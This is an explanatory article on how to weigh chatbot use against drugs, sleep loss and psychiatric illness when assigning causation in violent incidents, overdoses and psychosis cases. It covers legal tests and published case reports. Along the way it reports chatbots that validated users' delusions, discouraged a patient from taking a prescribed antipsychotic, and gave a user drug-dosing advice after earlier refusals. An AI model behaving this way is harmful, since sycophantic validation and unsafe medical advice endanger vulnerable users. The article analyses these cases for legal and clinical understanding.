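# Attributing causation when chatbot use coincides with drugs, mental illness and other risk factors in violent incidents

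## How one violent act can have several causes

When a person kills, attacks someone or dies by suicide, investigators sometimes find weeks or months of AI chatbot conversations on the person's phone. Often they also find a psychiatric history, drugs, prolonged poor sleep, or a threat that a relative had dismissed. Attributing causation means working out what each of these contributed. Police and coroners need to know this to explain what happened, and courts need to know it to decide who is liable. Psychiatrists need to know it because a patient whose illness would have returned without the chatbot may need different care from one who fell ill because of it.

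In *The Psychiatrist's Preview of Legal Cases Against Big AI* (Psychiatric Times, 2026), the psychiatrist Joe Pierre counted at least ten lawsuits by the end of 2025 against OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Character Technologies, the maker of the companion service Character.AI. They concerned six adults and four minors, seven of whom died by suicide. Their claims about causation are allegations, not findings. Clinicians also write about AI-associated psychosis, meaning psychotic symptoms, mostly delusions, that begin or worsen alongside intensive chatbot use. In *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026), Au Yeung, Morrin and colleagues prefer that term to the popular "AI psychosis" because it makes no claim about cause. The evidence available to them was media stories, single case reports and early observational data.

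### An invented incident

The facts of real cases are disputed, so this section starts with an invented one. A 34-year-old man had a psychotic episode at 25, recovered, and has taken no medication for years. In March he starts using amphetamine to get through night shifts and is soon sleeping about four hours a day. He comes to believe that a neighbour enters his flat while he is out. For six weeks he writes to a chatbot about the neighbour for hours at a time. The chatbot agrees that the pattern he describes is suspicious and helps him arrange his observations into a timeline. In May he attacks the neighbour with a hammer on the stairs. The police find amphetamine pills, an old hospital discharge letter and about 3,000 chatbot messages.

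His sister blames the illness, a colleague blames the pills, and the neighbour's lawyer blames the chatbot. All three could be right.

A but-for cause is something without which the event would not have happened as and when it did. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law*, the but-for test is by far the dominant explicit test of factual causation in both criminal law and tort law, the law of civil wrongs. In Robertson's (2009) account, a court applies the test to a negligent defendant by imagining the defendant's conduct corrected just enough to stop being negligent, changing nothing else, and asking whether the injury would probably still have happened.

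That procedure narrows the question about the hammer attack. If the fault lies in validation, meaning that the chatbot agreed with or elaborated on a false or dangerous belief, the right comparison is with a chatbot that declined to agree and perhaps suggested seeing a doctor, rather than with no chatbot at all. The man might then have calmed down. He might also have closed the app, carried on with his timeline in a notebook and attacked anyway, in which case the validation was not a but-for cause.

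Nobody can follow "change nothing else" quite literally, because whatever follows from the correction has to change too. If the man had not taken amphetamine, he would also have slept more, and he would not have been writing to a chatbot while he slept.

Rothman and Greenland (2005), in *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology*, count something as a cause of a case of disease if, without it, the case would not have occurred or would have occurred later. By that standard, the chatbot can be a cause of the man's attack on his neighbour in May even if, without it, he would have attacked in August.

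### Sufficient sets

Rothman and Greenland argue more broadly that causes work in groups. Epidemiologists call a group of conditions a sufficient cause if the conditions together produce an event and would fail to produce it if any one were missing. Each condition in the group is a component cause. For example, people say that a switch turns on a light because flipping the switch is usually the last step, but the light also needs a working bulb, sound wiring and a power supply.

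The causes in a set can act at different times. In another of Rothman and Greenland's examples, a head injury leaves someone with poor balance, and many years later that person slips on an icy path and breaks a hip. Both the old injury and the ice caused the fracture. Similarly, the psychotic episode at 25 could be an early cause of the hammer attack. The chatbot is more like the switch because it came late and is easy to see. It also leaves a complete written record, unlike an inherited vulnerability or a month of too little sleep. An investigator who starts from the transcript can easily mistake the best-recorded cause for the biggest one.

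Legal theory has a close counterpart, the NESS test. In *Causation in Tort Law*, Wright (1985) argued that a cause in fact is a necessary element of a sufficient set, which gives the test its name. According to *The Utility of the NESS Test of Factual Causation in Scots Law*, he was building on the legal philosophers H.L.A. Hart and Tony Honoré, who had a nearly identical test, and on the philosopher John Mackie.

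The NESS test and the but-for test usually give the same answer, but they differ when an event has more causes than it needs. Suppose that the man's cousin also phoned him every evening to agree about the neighbour, and that, given the illness and the drug, either the cousin or the chatbot would have been enough. The attack would still have happened if only one of them had been absent, so neither is a cause under the but-for test, which is absurd. Both are causes under the NESS test, because each belongs to a set of conditions that was sufficient for the attack without the other.

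The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that courts generally hold both wrongdoers liable in that situation, but mostly not when both were at fault for failing to act. On the same facts, a claim that a company's product encouraged a user could therefore have a different outcome from a claim that the company failed to raise an alarm.

All of this concerns cause in fact, which is whether the conduct contributed to the harm at all. Legal cause, or proximate cause, is whether the law should hold someone responsible for that contribution. Wright (1987), in *The Efficiency Theory of Causation and Responsibility*, insists on separating the two and illustrates the difference with the nursery rhyme in which a kingdom falls for want of a horseshoe nail. The missing nail was one of the causes of the kingdom's fall, but whether anyone should blame the blacksmith is a separate question.

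### Why the shares do not add up to 100%

The shares of an attack attributed to drugs and to chatbot use can add up to more than 100%. Rothman and Greenland illustrate this with hypothetical rates of head and neck cancer. Per 100,000 person-years, there is 1 case among people who neither smoke nor drink, 3 among those who only drink, 4 among those who only smoke, and 12 among those who do both. Assuming these differences are causal, the people who do both would have had a rate of 3 if they had not smoked, so smoking accounts for 9 of every 12 cases, or 75%. If they had not drunk, their rate would have been 4, so alcohol accounts for 8 of every 12, or 67%. The two shares add up to 142% because some cases needed both smoking and drinking and are counted twice.

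Now imagine 100 attacks by people who all had a psychotic illness, took stimulants and talked to a chatbot about a persecutor. If every attack needed all three, then treating the illness would have prevented all 100, and so would removing the drug, and so would removing the chatbot. Each factor's share is 100% and the total is 300%. A more mixed set of attacks, again with invented figures, might look like this:

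| What the attack needed | Attacks | Prevented by treating the illness | Prevented by removing the drug | Prevented by removing the chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illness, drug and chatbot | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Illness and drug | 25 | 25 | 25 | 0 |
| Illness and chatbot | 15 | 15 | 0 | 15 |
| All attacks | 100 | 100 | 85 | 75 |

The chatbot accounted for 75% of these attacks, even though the drug accounted for 85%. Subtracting the drug's share from 100% would wrongly limit the chatbot's share to 15%. Some cancer researchers made the same mistake after scientists at the US National Institutes of Health proposed in the 1970s that workplace exposures cause as much as 40% of cancer. They replied that smoking, diet and alcohol caused too many cases for the figure to be that high. The 40% may have been wrong, but Rothman and Greenland call the subtraction fallacious, because one case can have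 several causes and the sum of the shares therefore has no upper limit.

How much of the violence is attributed to each cause also depends on which people are compared. Certain fowl develop yellow shanks only if they have the right genes and eat yellow corn. A farmer who feeds yellow corn to several strains will attribute the color to genes, while a farmer who keeps only the susceptible strain and varies the feed will attribute it to diet. Similarly, a psychiatrist whose patients all have psychotic illness will notice what the violent ones had been taking or reading, while an engineer at a chatbot company who looks only at heavy users will notice that the violent ones were ill. The two can agree on every fact and still disagree about what causes the attacks.

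Courts sometimes divide damages by percentage, and they may consider the strength of each causal connection as well as degrees of fault. These percentages must total 100 because they divide a single sum of money. They don't measure how many attacks would have happened without the chatbot.

### What else the drug or the lost sleep might be doing

In most of the attacks in the table, the illness, the drug and the chatbot work together. They are joint causes, which means they belong to the same set of factors that together were enough to produce the attack. But a second factor in a case file may relate to the chatbot in other ways, and the conclusion depends on how the two are related.

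A risk factor may be a confounder, which means it affects both chatbot use and the outcome and so can make them seem causally linked. Amphetamine could be one here, because it keeps the man awake, giving him more hours to chat, and can produce paranoia by itself. If nothing else connects them, heavy chatting and violence go together although neither leads to the other. Loneliness could be another confounder. Kumari and Otermans (2026), in *Chatbot psychosis*, think it highly likely that loneliness, low self-esteem and stress make some people more susceptible to extensive AI use "and, subsequently," to delusions and paranoia. That wording could mean that loneliness produces the chatting and the delusions separately, or that it produces the chatting, which then produces the delusions. Taking away the chatbot would help only in the second case.

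A mediator is a step through which a cause produces its effect, such as lost sleep. John Torous, a Harvard psychiatrist who treats psychosis, says in the Harvard Gazette's *What to make of ‘AI psychosis’?* (2026) that even when a chatbot seems to have set off new symptoms, the person has often also been staying up all night and withdrawing from other people. Either can push someone with a genetic predisposition into psychosis. Chatbots are available at any hour, and *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* (2026) lists disturbed sleep and social withdrawal among the ways their use may raise risk.

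Whether lack of sleep counts as a defence depends on what caused it. If the man stayed up because of the chatbot, the sleep loss is part of the chatbot's effect, but if the pills kept him awake, it is part of a different explanation. Both may well have kept him awake. The pills and the short nights began in March, before the six weeks of messages, so the chatbot can't have started the sleeplessness, though it may have prolonged it. A researcher with data on thousands of users faces the same problem. Adjusting for sleep is right if poor sleep came first and led people to chatbots. If the chatting caused the poor sleep, the adjustment removes part of the effect the researcher wants to measure.

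The remaining possibility is an independent alternative, a complete sufficient set that does not include the chatbot. *Redundant causation from a sufficient cause perspective* describes how the same person can develop the same disease through any of several sets. The old illness, the amphetamine and four hours' sleep might have been enough to produce the hammer attack. A defendant who can show this has a strong argument, but it requires evidence that the alternative was complete in this man, in May, and not just that such attacks happen without chatbots. Even a complete alternative may not be the set that produced the attack. When one sufficient cause takes effect before another, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, courts attach liability to the one that operated and not to the one it forestalled.

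### When the illness comes first

Reverse causation, in which emerging illness causes heavy chatbot use, is a serious possibility because early psychosis leads people to look for explanations. According to the scoping review, people in a first psychotic episode often put questions related to their delusional ideas to search engines, and chatbots can now take the place of search engines. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* (2026) cites emerging evidence that people at elevated risk of psychosis are more likely to use digital media in problematic ways. Some people who were becoming ill would therefore probably have long, strange conversations with chatbots even if chatbots did no harm.

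Joseph Simpson, a forensic psychiatrist interviewed alongside Pierre in Psychiatric Times, expects the chatbot companies' first defence to be that the excessive use was a symptom of an illness that arose independently. He compares this to the long debate over whether cannabis leads to psychosis or people developing psychosis turn to cannabis. He expects that, without robust research on how chatbot use affects psychological functioning, experts for each side will argue the point case by case. He adds that the plaintiff's attorney, rather than any particular expert witness, typically has the job of persuading the judge or jury that the illness did not come first.

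The defence is strongest on how the illness began and much weaker on what happened afterwards, since an illness can lead someone to use a chatbot, which can then make the illness worse. Suppose the man in the hammer attack told his sister about the neighbour a week before he first mentioned the neighbour to the chatbot. The chatbot then did not give him the idea, but it could still have turned his suspicion into certainty, or kept his attention on the neighbour when he might have moved on. To test that, an investigator would compare what he believed about the neighbour, and what he planned to do, at the start and end of the six weeks.

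### Catalyst, amplifier, co-author or object

Torous and two co-authors have tried to sort cases by what the chatbot was doing in them. Matthew Flathers, a computer scientist, Spencer Roux, who contributed a patient's perspective, and Torous published *Beyond artificial intelligence psychosis* in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2026. Its abstract, on the website of the Division of Digital Psychiatry that Torous directs in Boston, names four roles:

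- catalyst, where the chatbot precipitates new symptoms in a previously healthy person;
- amplifier, where it worsens psychiatric symptoms that already existed;
- co-author, where it takes part in developing a harmful narrative;
- object, where it becomes the focus of the person's delusions.

Torous explains to the Harvard Gazette how a chatbot can be an object, an amplifier or a catalyst by considering what would happen without it. Someone who is developing schizophrenia decides that a chatbot has supernatural powers. The schizophrenia would probably develop without the chatbot, so the chatbot is only the object of the delusion. Another person manages a diagnosed illness well until a fake romance with a chatbot keeps them up all night and cuts them off from other people. Here the chatbot is closer to an amplifier. It would be a catalyst only for a person who was unlikely to fall ill without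 it.

Torous says the catalyst role is very rare because he and his colleagues generally agree that they are not seeing people come to hospital and say AI caused their illness. A psychosis specialist's impression carries some weight, but it comes from clinics, where patients may not volunteer that they use chatbots. Au Yeung and colleagues recommend that clinicians ask about chatbot use as routinely as they ask about drugs. Torous's stronger point is that media reports may leave out medical context, such as a family history of schizophrenia, so a person who looks like a catalyst case in a newspaper may not be one.

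The chatbot was not a catalyst for the man with the hammer, because he had already had an episode at 25. He resembles Torous's patient who was managing well, which suggests that the chatbot was an amplifier. The shared timeline also makes it a co-author. It was not the object, since his delusion was about the neighbour. The roles can therefore overlap, but they don't all imply the same thing about causation. To call the chatbot a catalyst or an amplifier is to claim that it changed the course of an illness, whereas the co-author role can be seen in a transcript and leaves open whether the man would have acted without the chatbot. None of the four roles accounts for the amphetamine.

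### Raising the risk and causing the event

Whether heavy chatbot use makes violence more likely is a different question from whether it caused a particular attack. Statisticians say the first concerns the effects of causes and the second the causes of effects. Courts hearing claims about drugs and other products draw a similar line between general and specific causation. *Unraveling Causality* (2025) uses counterfactual comparison for the first kind of question ("what if?") and sufficient sets of causes for the second ("why does it happen?").

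Whether chatbot use raises the rate of violence and whether it contributed to a particular attack are separate questions. If a million vulnerable people who avoid chatbots commit 20 attacks a year, and a comparable million who use them heavily commit 30, then chatbot use raises the risk by half and ten of the 30 attacks are excess. These figures don't identify which ten, and they don't rule out a chatbot's role in the other 20, because it may have made some of them happen sooner or taken the place of another trigger. *What Does the Population Attributable Fraction Mean?* discusses Greenland and James Robins's distinction between excess cases and cases in which a factor played a causal part. Chatbots could also contribute to attacks without raising the total. If they prevented as many attacks as they added, both groups would have 20, and some of the attacks among users would still have a chatbot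 among their causes.

Wright therefore refuses to treat raised risk as proof of causation in a single case. He says courts require a generalisation linking this kind of condition to this kind of result, and both the condition and the result must have occurred. The proof is stronger if the other conditions in the generalisation were also present, and it fails if a necessary one was missing. The court must then distinguish other plausible explanations.

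For the hammer attack, the generalisation would be something like "validating a persecutory belief sometimes leads a person with a psychotic illness to attack the supposed persecutor". The transcript can show whether the chatbot validated the belief, and medical records can show whether the man was ill. Ruling out other explanations is harder. The amphetamine in his blood is an alternative explanation to the chatbot only if the drug and the illness would have been enough to cause the attack without it. If all three were needed, proving that the drug contributed does not disprove that the chatbot did too. His history might help to show which is true. If he had taken the same pills for a run of night shifts the previous year, slept just as badly and left the neighbour alone, the explanation that leaves out the chatbot would be much weaker.

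## Hospital cases and an overdose in which drugs were also involved

Psychiatrists have begun to publish the kind of case history needed to assess the hammer attack, with doses, hours of sleep and sometimes the chat logs. The four reports discussed here are about hospital patients, and none describes an attack on anyone. They are relevant to violent cases because the dispute in those cases is often about whether a psychotic episode linked the chatbot use to the violence.

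### Ms. A

Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues (2025), psychiatrists at the University of California, San Francisco, described a 26-year-old medical professional whom they call Ms. A. She had depression, anxiety and attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), and took 150 mg of the antidepressant venlafaxine and 40 mg of the stimulant methylphenidate a day. She had no history of psychosis or mania. After being on call left her with a "36-hour sleep deficit", she started using GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. Most of her questions were mundane, but she also wanted to know whether her brother, a software engineer who had died three years earlier, had left behind an AI version of himself for her to find.

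She spent another sleepless night pressing ChatGPT to "unlock" information about her brother and urging it to use "magical realism energy". It warned her that it could never replace him, but it also listed online traces of him and wrote that "digital resurrection tools" were becoming real. As her conviction grew, it replied, "You're not crazy. You're not stuck. You're at the edge of something." Several hours later she was in a psychiatric hospital, agitated and disorganised, believing that ChatGPT was testing her and that she could talk to her brother.

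The hospital withheld the methylphenidate, tapered the venlafaxine and tried three antipsychotics. Her delusions disappeared on the third, cariprazine, and she went home after seven days with a diagnosis of "unspecified psychosis" and bipolar disorder still to be ruled out. Her outpatient psychiatrist then stopped the cariprazine and restarted the methylphenidate and venlafaxine. She went back to ChatGPT, named it Alfred after Batman's butler, and had long conversations with it about a possible romance. Three months later, short of sleep after air travel, she again believed she was in contact with her brother, and now also believed that ChatGPT was taking over her phone. The second episode ended after she spent three days in hospital and went back on cariprazine.

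When symptoms return after renewed exposure to a suspected cause, that is normally good evidence that it contributed. Here, however, the patient was again taking the stimulant and the antidepressant, losing sleep and using the chatbot, and she was no longer taking the antipsychotic. Her account had also moved to the newer GPT-5, which she found "much harder to manipulate", and Pierre and colleagues say that the second set of delusions arose largely without encouragement from ChatGPT. They accept that this supports a role for the chatbot that was "more coincidental than causal". They are much firmer about the first episode, concluding from the logs that the chatbot helped her delusions to form.

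Those two judgments are compatible. A first episode can make someone more vulnerable to a second, and the patient could return to an existing belief about the brother. A UCSF article about the case (2026) also raises the possibility that some people would have fallen ill anyway, but the chatbot made them ill sooner or more severely. Under Rothman and Greenland's definition, a chatbot that hastens an illness is a cause of it.

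### Three patients with other explanations

In the other three reports, a drug or an underlying illness is harder to overlook. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his 30s who fell ill after taking several drugs at a recreational event. *Machine Madness* (Caldwell and Ho, 2025) describes a 41-year-old freelancer, "Mr A", who called the police because he felt that unseen forces were targeting him over his work with AI. *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl who had a cold, was confused and had not slept when her parents brought her to an emergency department.

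| Patient | Drugs | Sleep | Chatbot use | Tests | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ms. A, 26 (Pierre and colleagues) | Methylphenidate 40 mg and venlafaxine 150 mg a day | 36-hour deficit, then a sleepless night | Began after the 36-hour deficit, hours to days before admission | None reported | Unspecified psychosis; bipolar disorder not ruled out |
| Man in his 30s (Shah and Morrin) | About 10 g of dried psilocybin mushrooms, 5 ml of liquid psilocybin, 1 g of ketamine, two lines of cocaine, four beers | About 5 hours over six nights | Transcript starts after the drugs and runs into the hospital stay | Routine blood tests normal; no brain scan | Substance-induced manic episode with psychotic features |
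| Mr A, 41 (Caldwell and Ho) | Cannabis, testosterone and growth hormone, doses not reported | Minimal | Increasingly long working hours | Urine screen and hormone levels supported the reported drug use | Psychosis related to substance use |
| Girl, 13 (Aquilina) | Highly caffeinated energy drinks, amount not reported | Total insomnia for a week | Thousands of messages over three months | Low fever and fast pulse; extensive tests found no physical cause | Bipolar affective disorder |

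The man in his 30s had no psychiatric history and no known family history of mental illness. He took the drugs before the chat in the transcript, and Shah and Morrin judge them the more likely cause and call any contribution from the chatbot speculative. In one reply, the chatbot told him, "Your brain isn't fried. It's finally unboxed." Much more of the transcript resembles that reply than the sensible advice it also contains, such as to sleep and not to leave his job without a plan.

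There is better evidence that ChatGPT affected his treatment. It discouraged him from taking olanzapine, an antipsychotic emergency doctors had prescribed, and he gave its advice as a reason for declining. He agreed to take the drug once he was detained. Some weeks later, after his care plan had banned ChatGPT, he refused olanzapine again and recovered anyway. ChatGPT therefore probably contributed to the first refusal, but he was evidently capable of refusing without it.

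After recovering, he also tried something close to Robertson's version of the but-for test by giving the same prompt to another developer's language model. He got a response suggesting that he speak to a doctor, so a safer answer was feasible. It is less clear whether he would have listened, since by his own account he was ignoring the same advice from his family, friends and doctors.

Mr A's history strongly implicates the drugs, because doctors had attributed an earlier psychosis to steroids and cannabis. Caldwell and Ho nevertheless think AI probably made him worse, because he was giving up sleep to work with it, which would make lost sleep a mediator. An emerging psychosis or the steroids could also explain why he worked long hours and slept little. He declined admission and went home the next day, so nobody could observe how he responded to stopping the drugs or the AI work, or to sleeping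 more.

The girl's messages began three months before she reached hospital, too early for her viral illness to explain them. She later recalled staying up for five hours at night talking to the chatbot. But she had a family history of mood disorder, and about two months after the mania she became depressed, which fits the bipolar diagnosis she then received. Someone writing up her case at discharge could easily have blamed the virus, the caffeine or the chatbot for what turned out to be the start of a recurring illness. Ms. A's episode could also turn out to be the start of one.

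### How drug-safety assessors judge a single case

Akanksha Dadlani, a Stanford psychiatrist who was not involved in treating Ms. A, told Live Science's *Diagnostic dilemma* that a retrospective case report can establish only correlation. Drug regulators can't be quite so strict, because single reports often reveal rare side effects. Their assessors ask whether the reaction followed the drug, whether it faded when the patient stopped taking the drug ("dechallenge"), whether it returned when the patient started again ("rechallenge"), and whether anything else could explain it.

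The Naranjo scale, which the pharmacologist C.A. Naranjo and colleagues in Toronto published in 1981, scores these considerations with ten questions. A total of 9 or more makes the drug a "definite" cause, 5 to 8 "probable", 1 to 4 "possible", and 0 or less "doubtful". The World Health Organization and the Uppsala Monitoring Centre in Sweden use the WHO-UMC system, which has categories but no points. A reaction is "certain" if it is a recognisable medical event, its timing and its response to stopping the drug are plausible, disease or other drugs don't explain it, and rechallenge, if needed, is satisfactory. It is "probable" if other explanations are unlikely, and "possible" if the timing is reasonable but disease or another drug could also explain it. The remaining categories are "unlikely" and two for reports with too little information.

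Pierre and colleagues did not score Ms. A. Applying the Naranjo questions to her first episode, and treating the second as the rechallenge, gives roughly the following:

| Question | Points available | ChatGPT | Methylphenidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are there earlier conclusive reports of this reaction? | Yes +1, no 0 | 0 | +1 |
| Did it begin after the exposure? | Yes +2, no −1 | +2 | +2 |
| Did it improve when the exposure stopped? | Yes +1, no 0 | +1 | +1 |
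| Did it return when the exposure resumed? | Yes +2, no −1 | +2 | +2 |
| Could something else have caused it on its own? | Yes −1, no +2 | −1 | −1 |
| Placebo response, drug level, dose response, past reactions, objective confirmation | −1 to +5 in all | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | | **4, possible** | **5, probable** |

The stimulant scores one point higher than the chatbot, solely because of the medical literature on other patients. The evidence from Ms. A's own case implicates both equally. Under the WHO-UMC system, each would be a "possible" cause, since the other could also explain what happened.

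Small changes in how the exposure is defined can change the chatbot's score a lot. If the suspected exposure is validation, rather than chatbot use in general, the second episode was hardly a rechallenge, and the 2 points for it no longer apply. GPT-5 might even count as a crude placebo, since using it was the same activity with most of the validation removed. The scale deducts a point when a reaction returns on placebo, which would leave a total of 1.

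The question about alternative causes can move the score the other way. Ms. A loses a point if the stimulant, the sleeplessness and her underlying condition could have made her psychotic "on their own". If they could have done so only in combination with the chatbot, the answer is no and the total rises from 4 to 7, which is "probable". To answer the question, an assessor must already know much of what the scale is supposed to determine. The scale works best when the possible causes are competing explanations, because when causes combine, as in a sufficient set, it tends to count other contributing causes as alternatives to the suspected one.

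### Where the method fails for conversation

A chatbot's replies depend partly on the user, whereas a tablet of methylphenidate contains the same drug whoever takes it. Ms. A had asked for magical realism. The replies also depend on the model, which changed between her two admissions, so a rechallenge with ChatGPT may not repeat the original exposure.

Chatbot use also has no measurable dose, so investigators cannot test whether greater exposure made the patient worse. They can count messages or hours, but three thousand messages about recipes are not a larger exposure than thirty that confirm a delusion. They could count validating replies instead, but two readers would have to agree on which replies qualify, and the same reply may matter more at four in the morning than at noon.

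Recovery after the exposures stop is the hardest evidence to interpret. A hospital admission usually ends the chatbot use, the drug use and the sleeplessness within a day or so, and doctors add an antipsychotic, so any of these changes could explain the recovery. Shah and Morrin's patient improved with sleep, abstinence, medication, therapy and a ban on ChatGPT, and no one could tell from that which of them had worked. To separate their effects, the exposures would have to end at different times, as they might for someone who gave up the chatbot in April and the stimulant in June. Even then, the patient would still remember the conversations after a drug would have left the body, and may have saved them, so symptoms that persist after the last message don't rule out the chatbot as a cause.

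### How often stimulants precede psychosis

Before chatbots were common, Lauren Moran and colleagues measured how often young people with ADHD developed psychosis after starting a prescription stimulant. For *Psychosis with Methylphenidate or Amphetamine in Patients with ADHD* (2019), they used American insurance records to follow 221,846 patients aged 13 to 25 who had recently started one of the two drugs, for an average of about eight months. They counted an episode when a new diagnosis of psychosis came with a prescription for an antipsychotic. There were 106 episodes among the 110,923 patients on methylphenidate, or about 1 in 1,050, and 237 among the same number on amphetamine, or about 1 in 470.

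Some of those people would have become psychotic anyway, and the study had no untreated group to show how many. In short placebo-controlled trials cited in the American prescribing information for these drugs, about 0.1% of patients on stimulants developed psychotic or manic symptoms, and none did on placebo. *Risk of Incident Psychosis and Mania With Prescription Amphetamines* (Moran and colleagues, 2024) later compared hospital patients with first-time psychosis or mania with other psychiatric inpatients. Taking prescribed amphetamine in the past month was associated with about 2.7 times the odds of psychosis or mania, and high doses with more than five times the odds. Methylphenidate, Ms. A's drug, was not associated with an increase.

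Psychosis is rare on any explanation, but Ms. A had already become psychotic. The chance that methylphenidate caused it therefore depends on how the drug's rate of 1 in 1,050 compares with the rates for her other risk factors and for their combinations, and is not itself 1 in 1,050. No such figure exists for the combination of lost sleep, a stimulant and a validating chatbot. The figures also concern prescribed doses, so they are of little use in assessing the case of a man who took ketamine, cocaine and 10 g of mushrooms at one event.

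### When the drug is how the advice did harm

The drugs are a possible alternative explanation to the chatbot in all four hospital cases, though in other cases a drug may be the means by which the chatbot did harm. *His psychosis was a mystery—until doctors learned about ChatGPT’s health advice* (Dolan, 2025) describes a 60-year-old man who arrived at a Seattle hospital convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him. He had bromide poisoning from a health experiment that he began after consulting ChatGPT. Proving that bromide made him psychotic does not clear the chatbot, because bromide is a mediator here. The remaining question is whether the chat led him to take it.

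Sam Nelson's death also involved both ChatGPT use and drugs. Nelson, a 19-year-old student at the University of California, Merced, died at home in San Jose on 31 May 2025. According to SFGATE's *A Calif. teen trusted ChatGPT for drug advice* (2026), the toxicology report found a fatal combination of alcohol, the sedative Xanax and kratom, a plant-based drug that can also depress breathing. His blood alcohol was 0.125%. He may also have used 7-OH, a much stronger relative of kratom.

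His mother gave SFGATE 18 months of his chat logs. In November 2023, ChatGPT refused to tell him how much kratom to take. He replied, "Hopefully I don't overdose then." Later versions gave him dosing advice and helped him plan his drug use. Two weeks before he died, a friend used his account to tell ChatGPT that he had taken 185 Xanax tablets. ChatGPT said that his life was in danger and urged him to get help, but over the next ten hours its replies shifted to advice on lowering his tolerance.

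At 12:21 a.m. on the day he died, after saying he had taken 15 grams of kratom, he asked ChatGPT whether a little Xanax would ease the nausea. ChatGPT warned that the combination was dangerous and told him to take Xanax only if he had not had other depressants such as alcohol. It then suggested 0.25 to 0.5 mg if the symptoms felt intense and offered further help, possibly with the sedating antihistamine Benadryl.

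His mother and stepfather sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco in May 2026. CBS News' *Their son died of a drug overdose after consulting ChatGPT* reports their allegation that he would still be alive but for ChatGPT's flawed programming. According to PPC Land's *Parents sue OpenAI after ChatGPT drug advice killed their son* (2026), they allege that GPT-4o had stored information about his "severe" substance use disorder, used it to personalise its drug advice, and dropped its objections when he pushed back. They also allege that it failed to recognise blurred vision and hiccups as signs of danger. SFGATE describes an exchange about blurred vision two weeks earlier, after he took kratom and Xanax together and survived.

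One of the family's lawyers went further in Tech Justice Law's press release, *Parents Sue OpenAI After ChatGPT Medical Advice Results in Overdose Death*, saying that ChatGPT did not give even the most basic warning that the mix could be fatal. This is hard to reconcile with the family's own complaint, which, according to PPC Land, quotes ChatGPT as writing in the same conversation that mixing sedatives and benzodiazepines, the class that includes Xanax, is "how people stop breathing".

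OpenAI called the death heartbreaking in a statement to Bloomberg Law, reported in *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice* (2026). It said that the conversations were with an earlier version of ChatGPT that is no longer available, that ChatGPT is "not a substitute for medical or mental health care", and that it has kept strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive situations. In the statement, OpenAI neither accepted nor disputed that the advice caused the death.

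### The but-for rule for mixed-drug deaths

The family's causal claim is true only if Nelson died because he added Xanax and he added it because of ChatGPT. In *Burrage v. United States* (2014), the U.S. Supreme Court set a rule in federal criminal law for the first kind of causal link.

Joshua Banka, a long-time drug user, died in 2010 after a binge that included heroin supplied by Marcus Burrage. Federal law sets a minimum of 20 years in prison for a dealer when death "results from" the use of the drug. Medical experts testified that several drugs, including heroin, had contributed to Banka's death, but they could not say that he would have lived without the heroin. The trial judge told the jury that a contributing cause was enough.

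The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously reversed. It held that the government cannot rely on a drug that merely adds to an "aggregate force" such as mixed-drug intoxication. The drug must be a but-for cause of the death, at least where it would not have been enough to kill by itself. The Court did not decide what happens when the drug would have been enough, which is the same problem as in the earlier example of the cousin and the chatbot.

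A but-for cause need not be the only cause, so the rule is less favorable to defendants than it may sound. Justice Antonin Scalia gave the example of a man already weakened by several diseases who is then poisoned. The poison is a but-for cause if he would have lived without it, even though the diseases contributed to his death. If it took the alcohol, kratom and Xanax together to stop Nelson's breathing, each was a but-for cause of his death, but if the alcohol and kratom would have killed him anyway, the Xanax was not a but-for cause. The phrase "fatal combination" could describe either case. To tell which is right, a toxicologist would want to know how much of each drug was in his blood and roughly how much he could tolerate.

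*Burrage* interprets one criminal statute, under which prosecutors must prove causation beyond reasonable doubt. The Nelson case is a civil claim under California law, where the usual test is whether conduct was a substantial factor in the harm, so *Burrage* does not bind the court in San Francisco. It is still useful for distinguishing whether something contributed to a death from whether the person would have lived without it.

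The evidence in the logs on the second link is mixed. Nelson thought of the Xanax himself, already had some, and had apparently survived an enormous dose two weeks earlier. SFGATE says that he did not follow ChatGPT's advice, because he had been drinking and the advice was conditional on having no alcohol. But he asked before acting, and he had often tried to avoid an overdose in earlier chats, so a firm answer might have persuaded him. Craig Smolin, a toxicologist at the University of California, San Francisco, told SFGATE that he would never recommend any dose of another depressant to someone using kratom, and that chatbots fail to ask the follow-up questions needed to give safe advice.

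The result also depends on which conduct the family blames. If they blame only the last exchange, the comparison is with a chatbot that asked whether he had been drinking and told him not to take the Xanax. If they blame 18 months of coaching, the comparison is with a chatbot that had kept refusing since 2023, and the size of his drug habit by May 2025 is then also in dispute. His reply to that first refusal suggests he might have looked for the doses elsewhere.

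## OpenAI's user figures and the coincidences to expect by chance

Doctors and journalists wrote about Ms. A and Sam Nelson because each came to harm after using ChatGPT. Hundreds of millions of people use it, and in any year some of them would become psychotic, kill themselves or attack someone even if chatbots had no effect. The number of coincidences to expect depends on the base rate, which is how often an outcome occurs in a population whether or not the suspected cause has any effect.

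### What OpenAI counted

The most widely quoted figures on users in distress come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). The company estimated that in a given week about 0.07% of active users, and 0.01% of messages, show possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania. It also estimated that about 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT then had about 800 million weekly users, according to Raicu's *About Chatbot Psychosis*, so the two groups would number roughly 560,000 and 1.2 million people. The groups overlap, so adding them would count some people twice.

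OpenAI wrote detailed guides to what a worrying conversation looks like, had outside mental health experts review its definitions, and then estimated how much of ChatGPT's real traffic fitted them. More than 170 clinicians helped with the wider project, mostly by writing and rating ChatGPT's replies. OpenAI does not report that anyone interviewed the users it counted or checked their medical records, so the figures describe conversations and are not diagnoses.

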